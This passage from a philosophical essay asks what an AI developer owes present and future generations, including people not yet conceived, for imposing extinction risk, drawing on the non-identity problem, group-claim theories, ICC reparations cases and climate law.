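Money can restore security against some dangers. A family living beside a store of explosives could use the money to move away. If the AI system threatened only to cut off electricity for a year, Ben could buy a generator and food. But he could not use money to escape a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

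Bringing Ben up to the security minimum requires reducing the yearly danger from 0.05% to 0.01%. Over eighty years, that would lower his chance of dying in the catastrophe from about 3.9% to 0.8%. Suppose the necessary safeguards cost $20 billion a year. Ben cannot buy them with his $5,000, but four million people could by pooling their payments. Each would be protected whether or not they contributed, so many would probably keep the money. It would be better for the developer to pay for the safeguards directly, or to switch the system off if no safeguard worked.

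If Ben has a right to security, the developer could not choose to pay him $5,000 a year and leave the danger as it was. Cash would at most substitute for security during the years he lacked it.

### Arbitrary limits and harms to the rich

Richard Arneson and others object that any exact minimum is arbitrary, because a tiny difference in someone's condition should not greatly change what others owe her. If the developer had to pay for the whole danger once it exceeded 0.01% a year, a person facing 0.01% would receive nothing, while one facing 0.011% would receive $1,100 a year. Charging the developer only for the danger above the limit removes this jump. The person facing 0.011% would then receive $100 a year, and Ben would receive $4,000.

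The limit chosen still matters a great deal, since Ben would receive $3,000 if it were 0.02% and nothing if it were 0.06%. Defenders of basic needs can answer the charge of arbitrariness by pointing to physical facts, such as how little food a person can survive on, but danger does not become intolerable at any comparable point. A legislature could reasonably choose any limit within a range, as it does with speed limits, but Ben's payment would then depend partly on that choice. Some cases would remain clear, because an imposed danger of 1% a year exceeds any plausible limit.

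A security minimum also raises Berkey's problem about Joe. Ben's parents knew about the system when they conceived him in 2031, and they caused him to exist below the minimum more directly than the developer did. Few people would say they wronged him. Matthew Hanser, whose view Harman discusses, argues that people who leave nuclear waste behind are responsible for the illnesses it causes because they are responsible for the waste being there. Ben's parents are not responsible for the AI system. Harman rejects Hanser's account because it cannot explain why Tammy, who did not cause her condition, acts wrongly. But the account gives a believable answer about Ben, and a defender of the security minimum could adopt it for dangers that somebody created.

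Another objection is that thresholds overlook harm to people who have plenty. In Meyer's example, a thief steals a convertible from a man who owns a mansion and a penthouse. The owner is still rich, so on the threshold condition alone the thief has not harmed him. Meyer answers with the disjunctive condition, which counts the theft as harm because the owner is worse off than he would have been without it. One could also keep the threshold condition and add a separate duty not to make people worse off.

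Either answer protects Ana if she is rich, but neither protects Ben, because the release did not make him worse off. The developer might add that the wealth Ben has because of AI already compensates him for the danger.

Davidson replies to that argument with an example. A farmer called Alfred has a leaking well that waters his neighbour Benjamin's land for free, while smoke from Alfred's burning rubbish damages Benjamin's crops. Benjamin gains more from the water than he loses from the smoke, but he can still demand that Alfred reduce the smoke, because Alfred cannot cancel the damage with a benefit they never bargained over. By the same reasoning, Ben's wealth does not determine what the developer owes him. But Benjamin already has a right to his crops, and the comparison applies to Ben only if he has a right to a certain degree of security.

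## The view that future generations hold the claim as a group

On this view, the claim to compensation belongs to a transgenerational community, a group that lasts while its members change. Ben has no safer life to compare with his own, but his country would almost certainly have existed whichever system the developer released. The country would therefore have a claim if the early release left it worse off than the later one would have.

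People already think about some groups this way. Suppose a factory slowly poisons a city's reservoir and nobody notices for ninety years. By then the residents are all different people, and many exist only because the factory brought their grandparents to the city. The city can still claim that it would have had clean water if the factory hadn't been careless.

### Page's displaced islanders

In *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change* (1999), Edward Page imagines a Pacific island state near the end of this century. The sea has covered part of the island, and some of the rest is too eroded and infertile to farm. Nearly everyone has left for the mainland, where they need a different language to find work, and the customs of earlier generations have lapsed. If earlier people had cut their emissions, none of these islanders would have existed, but the island community would have, and Page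 thinks its elders can complain on its behalf.

Page holds that an island community deserves concern and respect in its own right. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues more modestly that minority cultures should be protected because individuals need a culture to make meaningful choices about their lives. Page cannot rely on that argument, because it would reduce the community's complaint to those of individual islanders, who would not have existed otherwise. He relies instead on Charles Taylor, who observed that many people want their community to survive indefinitely, and not only because this would be good for them or their compatriots.

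Page also tries to fit groups into Scanlon's contractualism. Scanlon thought that people can owe a justification only to a being that has conscious experiences and for whom things can go better or worse. A language community can clearly flourish or decline, but it is much harder to believe that it has experiences of its own, beyond those of its speakers. A spokesman could state the community's objections, as a lawyer does for a company, but a contractualist would still need a reason to count them separately from the members' own.

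Page also appeals to the common conviction that it is worse when many deaths wipe out a small indigenous community than when the same number of unrelated people die. This suggests that something more than the individual lives is lost. But it doesn't show that the community itself loses it, since the survivors and the rest of humanity lose it too.

### Communities, states and generations

Avner De-Shalit's *Why Posterity Matters* (1995) gives the best-known account of a transgenerational community. Its members share a culture and debate its values, responding to earlier members and expecting later ones to continue the debate. Because living people see their own projects as part of the community's continuing life, they owe its future members a fair share of resources and a decent environment. They decide what this requires through political debate. De-Shalit thinks the tie weakens as values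 change, so people owe less to very distant generations, mainly to avoid seriously harming them. Ben would probably have the full claim, while Chidi might have only the weaker one.

De-Shalit bases the duty on belonging to the community, so his account is hard to apply to an AI developer. If Ben is born in Kenya and the developer is Californian, they may not share such a community. Page's account avoids this problem because outsiders can also fail to respect a community.

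Janna Thompson, in *Intergenerational Justice* (2009), starts from political societies. People have what she calls lifetime-transcending interests, such as wanting others to carry out their wills and continue work they cared about. Citizens who expect their successors to respect such wishes must accept similar duties to earlier and later generations. A state therefore keeps its old treaties and pays its old debts, and should also make amends for its old wrongs. Its government speaks for it, and citizens can hold the government to these commitments.

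This explains how a duty could last from 2027 until Ben is grown up. If his government had licensed the dangerous system, it would still be responsible in 2060, even though none of the original ministers would be in office. But Ben would then belong to both the group that owes the money and the group that receives it, so his own taxes would fund part of his compensation.

In *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), Edith Brown Weiss proposes a still larger group, the whole generation. She describes each generation as both a beneficiary entitled to use the planet and a trustee who must look after it for later generations. Its duties are to conserve the diversity of resources so that later people have as many options as earlier ones, to pass on the planet in no worse condition, and to give everyone fair access to what earlier generations left. The matching rights belong to generations rather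 than individuals, so in her view they do not depend on which people are born. A guardian or other representative could enforce them.

But a generation does not last the way a city does. None of the people alive in 2120 after the early release would have been alive then after the safer one. If a generation is defined by its members, the two releases lead to different generations, and the non-identity problem returns. If "the generation of 2120" only means whoever is alive then, the phrase is a description like Kumar's "people who will live in the distant future", and it remains unclear what the people who fit it have lost.

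Brown Weiss has a good reply to the non-identity problem for assets that one generation can hand down to the next. The same rivers and forests would exist under either policy, so one can compare their condition without asking who will use them. Safety from an AI system is not an asset of that kind. The duty she proposes to conserve options fits AI risk better, since extinction would leave later generations with no options.

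### Humanity, a nation and a cultural community

Three groups might bring a claim over the 2027 release.

| Claimant | Would it exist under the safer release? | What it might lose | Who could speak for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Yes | Some of its chance of surviving | No body with clear authority |
| A nation | Almost certainly | The same chance, and damage to public property | Its government |
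| Speakers of a small language | Probably | The use of the language | Elders or an elected council, if they have one |

If the safer system carried no risk, and we ignore other dangers, humanity would be certain to survive to 2120 under the safer release. Under the early release, with a 1% risk in the first year and 0.05% in each of the next 92, its chance of surviving would be about 94.5%. Humanity would therefore have faced a smaller risk under the safer release, which is not true of Ben. Humanity's loss also includes the possibility that Chidi is never born, which contractualists such as Finneron-Burns leave out.

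Money cannot compensate humanity as a whole, because the developer's owners are part of humanity. If they pay $10 billion, humanity is no richer than before. A payment from one nation can make up another's loss, but it only redistributes wealth among humans. Reducing the danger would restore humanity's position, so a claim on its behalf leads back to safety work.

A nation can gain from a foreign developer's payment, and it has a government to collect the money. But on the group view, a nation's claim depends on how it would otherwise have fared, so the benefits of the early release also count. Suppose a failure of the system causes $20 billion of damage to a country's public power grid, while two extra years of AI have added $60 billion to its economy. That country may have no claim, though a neighbour with the same damage and no growth from AI would have one.

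The cultural community suffers a different kind of loss. Suppose a language has 5,000 speakers, and the 2027 system works only in widely spoken languages. Children do their schoolwork with the system and stop using their own language. The developer would have had time to include that language if it had waited until 2029 to release the system. This case is close to Page's island, and his argument is most persuasive here. But the community would have lost its language even if the system had been perfectly safe, so its claim is not about the risk of catastrophe.

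### Whether the loss belongs to the group or its members

One might say that a nation's loss is the sum of its members' losses. If so, people born because of the early release add nothing to the sum, since the release made none of them worse off. The nation could claim only for the losses of Ana and others who would have existed anyway.

If the nation's loss is something more than its members' losses, the claim survives, but the compensation goes to the nation, not to Ben. Suppose the language has only 200 speakers left in 2100, all of whom exist only because of the early release. The developer could repair some of the damage by paying for teachers and dictionaries. A speaker who preferred cash could not insist on it, because the loss was the community's.

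This is less troubling when the group owns something its members use. Cleaning the city's reservoir restores the city's property, and residents benefit whenever they drink from it. A similar claim over AI would be strongest if AI damaged a power grid or a hospital network. For the danger of extinction, the only comparable thing to repair is the AI system.

Group claims also give power to whoever speaks for the group. In 2027 a government might accept $5 billion from the developer and agree in return that the nation has no further complaint. That agreement could settle a claim belonging to the nation before Ben was conceived, but the government would need some separate authority to waive a claim belonging to Ben himself.

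### If AI changes the group itself

Page recognises that some groups would owe their existence to the choice they complain about, and calls this the extended non-identity problem. For example, a town might grow up around a data centre built for the 2027 system. Without the early release the town would not exist, so no one can claim that the release left the town worse off. Page replies that such cases will be less common for groups than for individuals, because nations usually last many times longer than their members.

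A group that already existed in 2027 is in the same position as Ana, since the release can damage or destroy it. But advanced AI could also change a group so much that it is unclear whether the same group has survived. De-Shalit's communities depend on a continuing argument about shared values. If by 2120 people in Chidi's country take most of their values from conversations with AI systems and no longer read or care about what Ana's generation thought, his community may be a new one. The old community would have suffered a loss but no longer exist to receive payment, and the new one would not have existed under the safer release.

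States are more durable, because governments usually treat a state as the same one even after a revolution or a complete change of population, and humanity is more durable still. But the features that make a state last, such as its borders and debts, are not the ones that led Page to respect communities for their own sake. A country that kept its seat at the United Nations but lost every custom it had in 2027 could still receive compensation, though Page's reason for paying it would be largely gone.

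### What the International Criminal Court has awarded

The International Criminal Court tries people for offences such as war crimes and crimes against humanity, and it can order those it convicts to repair the harm. *Repairing transgenerational harm in the Ongwen case before the International Criminal Court* (Cohen, 2025) describes three cases in which the court's judges considered transgenerational harm, the harm that traumatised parents pass on to their children.

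Five people born after a 2003 attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro sought reparations from Germain Katanga, a militia leader convicted as an accessory. In 2017 the trial judges accepted that the five probably suffered from transgenerational harm but found no proof that the attack had caused it. Appeal judges asked for fuller reasons, and in July 2018 the trial judges refused reparations again. According to International Justice Monitor's *Why Judges Declined to Offer Reparations to Victims of Transgenerational Harm*, the judges thought the attack was more likely to have affected an applicant born soon after it than one born later, and noted that other violence in the district could have contributed. By that reasoning, Chidi, born 93 years after the release, would find it very hard to prove causation.

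The ICC's *Summary of the Addendum to the Reparations Order of 8 March 2021* (2023) sets out what such a child must show in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander. The crime must have harmed the parent, the child must also have suffered harm, the child's harm must arise from the parent's, and the two must be parent and child. The judges did not presume that victims' children had suffered harm, so each child has to provide evidence. Appeal judges upheld this approach in November 2024.

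In February 2024 the judges set the liability of Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, at about €52.4 million for an estimated 49,772 victims. Traldi, in *Introductory Note to Situation in Uganda (Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen) (Reparations Order)*, calls this the largest reparations order in the court's history. Appeal judges unanimously confirmed the order in April 2025, in *The Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen* (2025).

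Part of this order bears directly on Ben. The ICC's *Summary of the Reparations Order of 28 February 2024* (2024) counts children born of rape, forced marriage, forced pregnancy and sexual slavery as direct victims, because their harm resulted directly from those crimes. Like Kavka's slave child, they would not have existed without the wrong. The causation test in the Ntaganda case helps to explain how they can still qualify. It requires that the harm would not have happened but for the crime, and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The first condition is met because the child would not have existed to be harmed without the crime, and the test does not require that she would have been better off without it.

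Most judges in wrongful life suits required that further comparison and rejected the child's claim. The ICC's practice shows that a court can do without it, though the ICC's cases involved atrocities and children who had suffered serious harm. If Ben is healthy and has only been exposed to a danger, he would have trouble showing any harm.

These children also claim as individuals. The court called its award to Ongwen's victims collective and community-based, but by "community" it meant the eligible victims, and it expressly excluded the wider population of northern Uganda. It chose a collective award mainly because assessing nearly 50,000 people one by one would have taken too long. A smaller part of the Ntaganda case comes closer to Page's view. After an attack on a health centre in Sayo, the judges recognised as victims the centre, its patients and staff, and the community of Sayo and its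 surroundings as a whole. They put Ntaganda's liability for that attack at $130,000.

Ochi (2025), in *Reparations to Future Generation before the ICC*, argues that the court is right to compensate people born after a crime, but that different victims need different justifications. Ochi divides them into three kinds, which can be matched with possible claims about AI:

| Kind of victim | Source of the harm | Philosopher Ochi relies on | A possible AI case |
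|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The crime itself | Lukas Meyer | Ben falls below a minimum because of the system |
| Dependent | Failure to repair harm to people alive at the time | George Sher | Ben grows up poor because nobody compensated his injured parents |
| Community-level | Harm to the community | Avner De-Shalit | Chidi grows up in a community that has lost its language |

Only the case for community-level victims depends on the idea of a lasting group. Ochi requires a causal link between the harm to the community and the harm to the later person. The community would have kept its language under the safer release, but Chidi can't claim the same for himself because he would not have been born. De-Shalit's idea therefore explains why the community has a claim, but a further argument, perhaps Meyer's, is needed to explain why the community's loss harms Chidi.

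### Duties to future generations in constitutional and human rights law

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against the country's 2019 climate law. The German constitution makes the state responsible for protecting the natural foundations of life, with future generations in mind. The court found that the state's duty to protect life and health also extends to future generations. But it described this duty as purely objective, meaning it binds the state without giving the unborn a right they can enforce. The court said that neither unborn individuals nor future generations as a whole have basic rights yet.

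The complaints succeeded in part because the law affected people already alive. It allowed so much pollution before 2031 that young complainants might later face drastic limits on their freedom, and the court ordered parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. A young Ana might make a similar argument against a law that let hospitals come to depend on a dangerous AI system that the state would later have to switch off. Her argument would be weaker, because the German judges could start from an estimate of how much carbon dioxide the country could still emit, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI risk.

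In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice described present generations as trustees of humanity, which is close to Brown Weiss's language. The court used fairness between generations to guide its interpretation of states' existing duties, and did not declare a new right to compensation.

The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues, 2023) go much further, holding that future generations, including "persons, groups and peoples", are already entitled to human rights. A state violates these rights if it develops or uses AI systems that threaten their full enjoyment, and businesses must remedy the harm they cause. Anyone in a future generation who faces a substantial and foreseeable risk of a violation counts as a victim, so Ben could be one even if the catastrophe never happens. Compensation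 is due for damage that nobody can prevent or repair. The principles suggest representing future people through guardians, trustees, commissioners or reserved seats in parliament.

Experts, many of them current or former United Nations human rights officials, wrote the principles, which do not bind any state. The experts say the principles both clarify existing law and develop it, so a court could accept one part and reject another. The German court's view that future generations do not yet have basic rights is hard to reconcile with the principles.

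Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, cite Parfit's problem and respond that one can specify classes of future people, such as the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. This answers the objection that nobody knows who those people will be. But Parfit's problem would remain even if someone knew all their names, because a different policy would have led to different people being born.

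### How a payment to the group would reach Ben or Chidi

Suppose the developer pays $8 billion to a country of ten million people in 2028. The government could give every resident $800 that year. The country would then have received its compensation, but Ben would get nothing. The government could instead invest the money and spend only the return. At 3% a year after inflation, that would provide $240 million annually, or $24 a person if the population stayed the same, and Ben and Chidi would each receive as much per year as anyone else. The nation's claim does not by itself require the government to invest the money. A legal trust or some other safeguard would also be needed to stop later governments from spending the capital.

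In an interview (Harikrishna 2025, *How Can the ICC Balance Perpetual Harm with Finite Justice?*), Ochi raises the related problem that a convicted person's liability would never end if every later generation could claim. Ochi suggests the court could limit payment to people alive when it makes the order. If a court ordered the developer to pay in 2035, Ben would receive a share at age three or four, and Chidi would receive none. Ochi presents this as a practical limit on what a court can do, not as a judgment that people born later deserve nothing. The alternative is a lasting form of reparation, such as a memorial, which benefits people whenever they are born.

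Ochi also accepts that a court would be wrong to impose the label of victim on someone born decades later, and thinks the application process helps because people can choose not to apply. With a payment to a whole nation, they would have no such choice, and Ben would receive his $24 as a citizen whether or not he thought the developer had wronged him.

Citizenship is also a poor guide to who has faced the danger. If Ben's family emigrates in 2040, he may lose his share, while a child who arrives the same year gains one. Both have lived with the same 0.05% yearly risk, and so has everyone in countries whose governments never made a claim.

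## Does it matter whether the risk is imposed before or after someone is conceived?

The 2027 release endangers Ben, and so does each year's decision to keep the system running. Once he exists, someone may also fail to compensate him or his family. The non-identity problem arises only for acts that affect who comes to exist, so whether it applies to Ben's complaint depends on which act he is complaining about.

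| Act | Would Ben exist if they had acted differently? | What he can compare his life with |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the system in 2027 | No | Nothing |
| Keeping it running in a year after his conception | Yes | His life if the operator had switched it off |
| Failing to pay him or his parents after his conception | Yes | His life with the money |

Herstein (2009), in *Historic Injustice, Group Membership and Harm to Individuals*, uses Parfit's term "same-people choice" for an act that affects someone who would have existed either way. One decision can be a same-people choice for Ben but not for someone younger. Keeping the system running in 2040 affects which children people conceive in 2041, but not whether Ben exists, because he is already about eight. For Chidi, who is born in 2120, every decision until shortly before his birth is like the release. Only later decisions can leave him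 worse off than he would otherwise have been.

### Ben's danger year by year

Ben's 3.9% chance of dying in the catastrophe builds up at 0.05% a year over eighty years, and none of it comes from the system's dangerous first year. So if the operator can switch the system off at any time, almost all of this risk comes from decisions people make after Ben exists.

The same is true of most of the risk to Ana. The release exposes her to a 1% risk in the first year, and the decisions to keep the system running over the next 49 years add about 2.4%.

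If the operator had shut the system down for good in 2032, Ben would have avoided the risk from every later year as well. But blaming the 2032 decision for his entire lifetime risk, and then blaming the 2033 decision for most of it again, would be double counting. It is simpler to hold each year's operator responsible for that year's 0.05% risk.

Whether Ben is harmed in the ordinary comparative sense also depends on what he gains. Suppose the system's medical advice lowers his risk of dying from illness in 2050 from 0.10% to 0.03%. He gains more safety than he loses, so he is better off than if the operator had switched the system off.

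Ben might still say that the operator should have made the system safer. *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice* (Winterbottom, 2012) measures wrongful harm against what would have happened if the agent had done the least that duty required. If Bob has a duty to pay someone $100 and pays nothing, he leaves them $100 below that baseline, and if he pays $200, he leaves them $100 above it. If the operator had a duty to reduce the danger to 0.01% a year, and could have done so without losing the medical advice, it exposed Ben to an extra 0.04% risk a year. The medical advice does not reduce that figure, because he would have had it anyway.

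A security minimum might set the same limit, but Ben no longer needs a special account of harm to rely on it. He only needs a reason to think that the operator had the duty and that exposure to danger counts as a loss even if nothing happens.

### Debts that nobody paid

Failing to pay Ben is wrong only if he was already owed the money. A stranger who does not give him $5,000 leaves him $5,000 worse off than if she had, but she does not wrong him. If the developer owed Ben nothing for the release, refusing to pay him in 2050 does not create a debt. But the developer may have owed his parents money, and their loss may have been passed on to him.

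George Sher and Bernard Boxill each developed this idea in the early 2000s, in articles about reparations for historic injustice. Suppose that Ana is Ben's mother, and that in 2027 the developer owes her $50,000 for the danger but does not pay. Ben cannot complain that it failed to pay her in 2028, because if it had paid, she might have moved house and had a different child. But the developer still owes her the money in 2032, when Ben exists. If it paid her then, she would spend $15,000 on his care and education, so continuing to withhold the money leaves him $15,000 worse off. If the developer never makes up that loss, Ben's children may later have a similar claim for what they lose after their conception.

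The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* illustrates the argument with an American family. Tom and Beulah are freed from slavery, but the government still denies them civil rights and the compensation it owes them. They later have a daughter, Eulah, who grows up in poverty and ignorance because her parents had no chance to escape those conditions. She would not exist without slavery, or without some of what the government did to her parents before her conception. Her claim therefore rests only on what the government did, and failed to do, after she was conceived.

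Eulah's claim is for her own losses, so it may be larger or smaller than her parents' claim. The entry compares Eulah's case to that of a man who breaks a woman's arm and refuses to pay her the $100 he owes. He may come to owe her another $1,000 for the month she spends in pain because she cannot afford to have the arm set.

Eulah may also inherit what the government owed her parents. Inheritance avoids the non-identity problem in a different way, because an heir does not have to show that she is worse off than she would have been. Everyone born after 2027 will be descended from people who were alive then, so even Chidi might inherit part of a claim over the release. But his share would depend on his ancestors' wills and how many children they had, not on the danger he faced.

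American courts have not been receptive to such claims. Herstein describes nine suits that descendants of slaves brought against companies involved in slavery. A federal court rejected them, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing and had sued too late, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of several claims.

Ramon Das instead compares people within a single generation, asking whether a living person would have been better off in another group. Das concedes that this works poorly for Black and white Americans, because it is far from obvious that a Black child would be better off growing up in a white family. The comparison also doesn't support a claim by Ben over the risk of extinction, since he would face the same 0.05% a year in any family or country.

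### What Ana would have done with the money

Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, tries to fill a gap in Sher and Boxill's argument. The developer owes the $50,000 to Ana, who might have spent it all on travel. Ben would then have received nothing and could not have blamed the developer. His loss therefore seems to depend on a choice Ana was entitled to make, like the loss of a gift he had no right to expect.

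Cohen answers that a parent is not free to spend such money entirely as she likes. This is plausible, since parents owe their children a decent upbringing, but that duty limits what Ben can claim. If Ana was already able to give him everything she owed him, the developer's failure to pay her would have deprived him only of things she did not owe him.

Winterbottom thinks Cohen has misread the argument. Boxill, following John Locke, holds that someone who wrongs one person can owe compensation to another who suffers as a result. Winterbottom gives the example of a governor who plans to spare a condemned prisoner, but the prisoner's enemy forces her to let the execution go ahead. The governor was free not to spare the prisoner, but the enemy still owes the prisoner's family something. Someone can therefore be owed compensation for losing a benefit that another person was free to withhold.

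Winterbottom still agrees with Cohen that the argument is incomplete, because the child needs a right of her own. That could be a right not to be harmed by negligence. Ben could have that right without a right to his mother's money, and a developer that withholds payment from millions of parents can foresee that some of their children will be deprived as a result.

In an earlier article (2008), Herstein objected that Sher's approach cannot support some historic claims that seem legitimate. Herstein prefers to explain them by the harm people suffer through groups that are central to who they are. Sher's approach depends on a loss passing from each generation to the next, and the loss can easily shrink or stop along the way. If each generation would have spent 30% of what it was owed on its children, Ana's missing $50,000 costs Ben $15,000, his child $4,500 and his grandchild $1,350. Chidi,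 a generation later, loses $405, ignoring interest. If Ana worked extra hours to make up Ben's share, he lost no money, and his children cannot trace a loss through him.

Sher's argument is also unrelated to the danger Ben himself faces. If the developer had paid Ana in full in 2027, Ben would have no claim of this kind, but he would still have a 3.9% chance of dying in the catastrophe.

### Setting the target and sharing the cost

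If people who already exist have ordinary claims, solving the non-identity problem may seem unnecessary. Lukas Tank argued in 2022 that it is now unnecessary for climate change, because so many people already conceived will suffer from a hotter world that their interests alone justify cutting emissions as fast as possible.

Corvino (2025) accepts in *The burden-sharing implications of the fixed-identity argument in climate ethics* that these people's interests can determine how quickly to cut emissions, but not who should bear the cost. About a third of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry was emitted before 1980, while more than 70% of the people now alive were conceived after that. If they would not exist without the earlier emissions, those emissions did not leave them worse off, so a country that emitted a great deal before 1980 owes them no compensation. Governments then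 need another way to share that part of the cost, such as asking richer countries to pay more.

Excluding older emissions could make a large difference to who pays. Before 1980, the countries that now make up the European Union emitted more than six times as much as China. In 2023, China emitted 8.4 tonnes per person and the European Union 5.6. The exclusion therefore benefits Europe much more than China. Some emissions since 1980 are excluded too, because rapid cuts from that year would have changed the identity of everyone born since 1990, about half of the world's population.

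Corvino doubts that Sher's argument can cover the older emissions. Early emitters may have owed compensation to people alive at the time, but they did not know it. Someone who discovers that she has caused harm may have to compensate for it from then on, but she cannot be at fault for failing to do so before anyone could have known about the harm.

Tank's argument is strong when applied to AI. Billions of people like Ana already exist, and Charles Jones's calculation supported heavy spending on safety even when it gave no weight to future generations. But Corvino's problem about cost also applies. Suppose that in 2090 governments need $100 billion to make the 2027 system safe. Everyone who was alive at the release would be at least 62 by then, and only they could claim that the release left them worse off. As they die, the developer's debt for the release shrinks. Governments would have to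 raise a growing share of the money from whoever could afford it, including people who never profited from the system.

Corvino makes a similar point about the price governments put on a tonne of carbon dioxide. If only people already conceived count, the price must leave out much of the damage it will do. If the developer paid a single fee in 2027 to cover the danger from the system's release, that fee would likewise leave out Ben's 3.9%. But a fee for each year the system runs could cover everyone alive in that year, including Ben in 2050 and Chidi in 2130.

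AI also differs from climate change in two ways that strengthen later-born people's claims to compensation. Carbon dioxide released in 1950 stays in the air whatever anyone now decides, while an AI system may need someone to keep running it. And AI developers can hardly claim they were unaware of the danger, since Dario Amodei and others have publicly acknowledged it.

### Ben's chances before the release

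On another reply, Ben's existence does not count in favour of the 2027 release. *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out Melinda Roberts's version in two steps. First, Ben could have existed under the safer release. If the developer had waited, no law of physics would have prevented his parents from conceiving at the same moment, with the same egg and sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* distinguish a probabilistic reading of how future people depend on present acts from a "necessarian" one. On a strict necessarian reading, the non-identity problem arises only if Ben could not have existed under the safer release.

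Second, given only what the developer could know just before it chose, Ben's chance of existing was equally tiny under either release. Suppose that chance was one in a trillion, and that a life without the danger is worth 100 to Ben and a life with it is worth 96. The safer release then offered him an expected value of 100 trillionths and the early release only 96 trillionths, so the early release was worse for him in prospect.

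But the two chances may not always be equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the European Commission found that its Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to the birth of more than a million babies. A possible child of a Finnish student and a Spanish student was unlikely to exist, but much more likely with the programme than without it. The early release might similarly bring together workers who would otherwise have lived in different countries. If that made Ben's existence even 5% more likely, his expected value would be 96 × 1.05, or 100.8 trillionths, and the early release would have been better for him in prospect.

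Kavka's slave child case raises a related objection. The couple would have had no child together without the contract, so the child's chance of existing otherwise seems to be zero. Roberts replies that this only predicts what the couple would have done, and that they could have refused the contract and still conceived the same child. Roberts adds that most people who have studied the question reject the simple test of what would have happened without the act, as the first Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, did in the 1930s.

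The poisoned traveller in the desert shows why that test can fail. But rejecting the test does not mean that any possible alternative can serve as the baseline for compensation. Suppose a bus company's carelessness makes a passenger too late to buy a lottery ticket. She could have chosen the winning numbers, but the company does not owe her the jackpot. Ben's life under the safer release was possible in the same sense, but it was far less likely than her winning the lottery.

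Roberts's argument also makes it hard to set the size of the payment. At the American figure for preventing a death, Ben's lifetime danger is worth about $390,000. If he had a one in a trillion chance of existing, his expected loss just before the release was far less than a cent. Countless possible people who never came to exist lost a prospect of about the same value. The argument can help explain why the release was wrong, but it supports either a negligible payment to Ben or one based on a life he would almost certainly never have had.

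### Where later decisions do not help

Ben's claim over the yearly decisions assumes that someone can still switch the system off. If the developer publishes the system's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, people may copy them until nobody can remove them all. If the system then keeps running whatever anyone does, no later decision exposes Ben to the danger, and all of his 3.9% comes from the release. What he can claim depends on when the last chance to stop it comes:

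| Last chance to stop the system | Ana can complain about | Ben can complain about | Chidi can complain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2027 release | The release | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2050 | The release and later decisions | Decisions after his conception | Nothing |
| No last chance | The release and later decisions | Decisions after his conception | Decisions after his conception |

An operator that lets the last chance pass in 2050 is responsible for all the danger that follows, not only for that year's 0.05%. Ben has about sixty years left to live with the system, so that decision gives him a further 3% chance of dying in the catastrophe. Chidi will face the full 3.9%, but he has not yet been conceived in 2050.

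If developers owed compensation only to people they left worse off, a developer could, perversely, avoid owing Ben anything by ensuring before he was conceived that its system could not be switched off. This would wrong Ana, and perhaps also be impersonally wrong, but the developer would owe Ben less than if it had kept the system under control. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reconsider the views on which the release itself can wrong him.

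Some harm may already be under way when a person is conceived. Suppose that in 2029 the system introduces a hidden flaw into the software that controls a dam, and the dam fails in 2045 and injures Ben. If nobody could have found the flaw, nobody wronged him after his conception by failing to repair it, for the reason Corvino gives about early emitters. If the developer found the flaw in 2035 and kept quiet, its silence left him worse off. He may also have a claim if the developer never inspected the software, provided that it had a duty to do so and an inspection would have revealed the flaw in time.

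By 2060, hospitals and food suppliers may depend on the system so heavily that switching it off suddenly would give Ben a 0.2% chance of dying that year, four times the risk of keeping it on. Keeping it running would then be better for him than a sudden shutdown, but the operator may still owe him a gradual replacement if that would reduce the danger without closing the hospitals. However, if society was already dependent by 2031, the decisions that left the operator with such poor options also helped bring Ben into existence.

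Finally, the people who keep the system running may not be the people who released it. Suppose the developer sells it in 2045 to a company that earns $1 billion a year from it. The buyer cannot excuse itself because someone else created the danger, since it could switch the system off. So Ben's claim for the years after the sale is against the buyer, but the extra $40 billion from the early release has gone to the developer's shareholders. If both companies expect the buyer to owe compensation, the buyer will offer less for the system, and the developer will bear part of the cost. If a court recognises the debt only in 2060, the sale price will not have allowed for it.

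## Is anything owed for an extinction risk that never comes about?

Suppose the operator switches the 2027 system off in 2100, and it has never hurt anyone. Ben, now 68, asks the developer to pay him for the danger he has lived with since birth. The developer's lawyers reply that nobody would have survived to claim anything if the catastrophe had happened, and that nobody has lost anything because it did not. By this reasoning, a company could risk killing everyone on Earth and owe nothing, whether or not the catastrophe happened.

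Paying compensation in advance would avoid the problem that extinction leaves no survivors to receive it. But if people who come through a danger safely are no worse off for having faced it, the developer owes them nothing, whether before or after the danger.

| Person | Catastrophe in 2050 | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Loses the rest of her life | Lives with the danger from 2027 |
| Ben | Loses the rest of his life, aged 18 | Lives with the danger from birth |
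| Chidi | Never exists | Lives with the danger if the system still runs |
| Bea | Never exists | Never exists |

Bea, the child whose parents would have conceived her under the safer release, never exists whether or not the catastrophe happens, so she has no complaint. Chidi can have one only if humanity survives until his birth. Some people may have ordinary losses even if the catastrophe never comes, as Ana would if fear of the system led her to spend $2,000 on counselling. A claim based only on exposure to the danger is harder to establish.

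### Whether a risk is itself a harm

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam. He never notices her. Most people would agree that Beth wronged Adam, but it is less clear that she harmed him.

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argued that exposing someone to a risk harms them even if the risk never comes about. A student essay in *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013) explains that Finkelstein treats this exposure as equivalent to "outcome harms" such as physical injury. John Oberdiek argues that the exposed person loses a safe option. On his account, people need a range of safe options to run their own lives, and someone who hides a trap on a path takes one away, even from a walker who goes another way.

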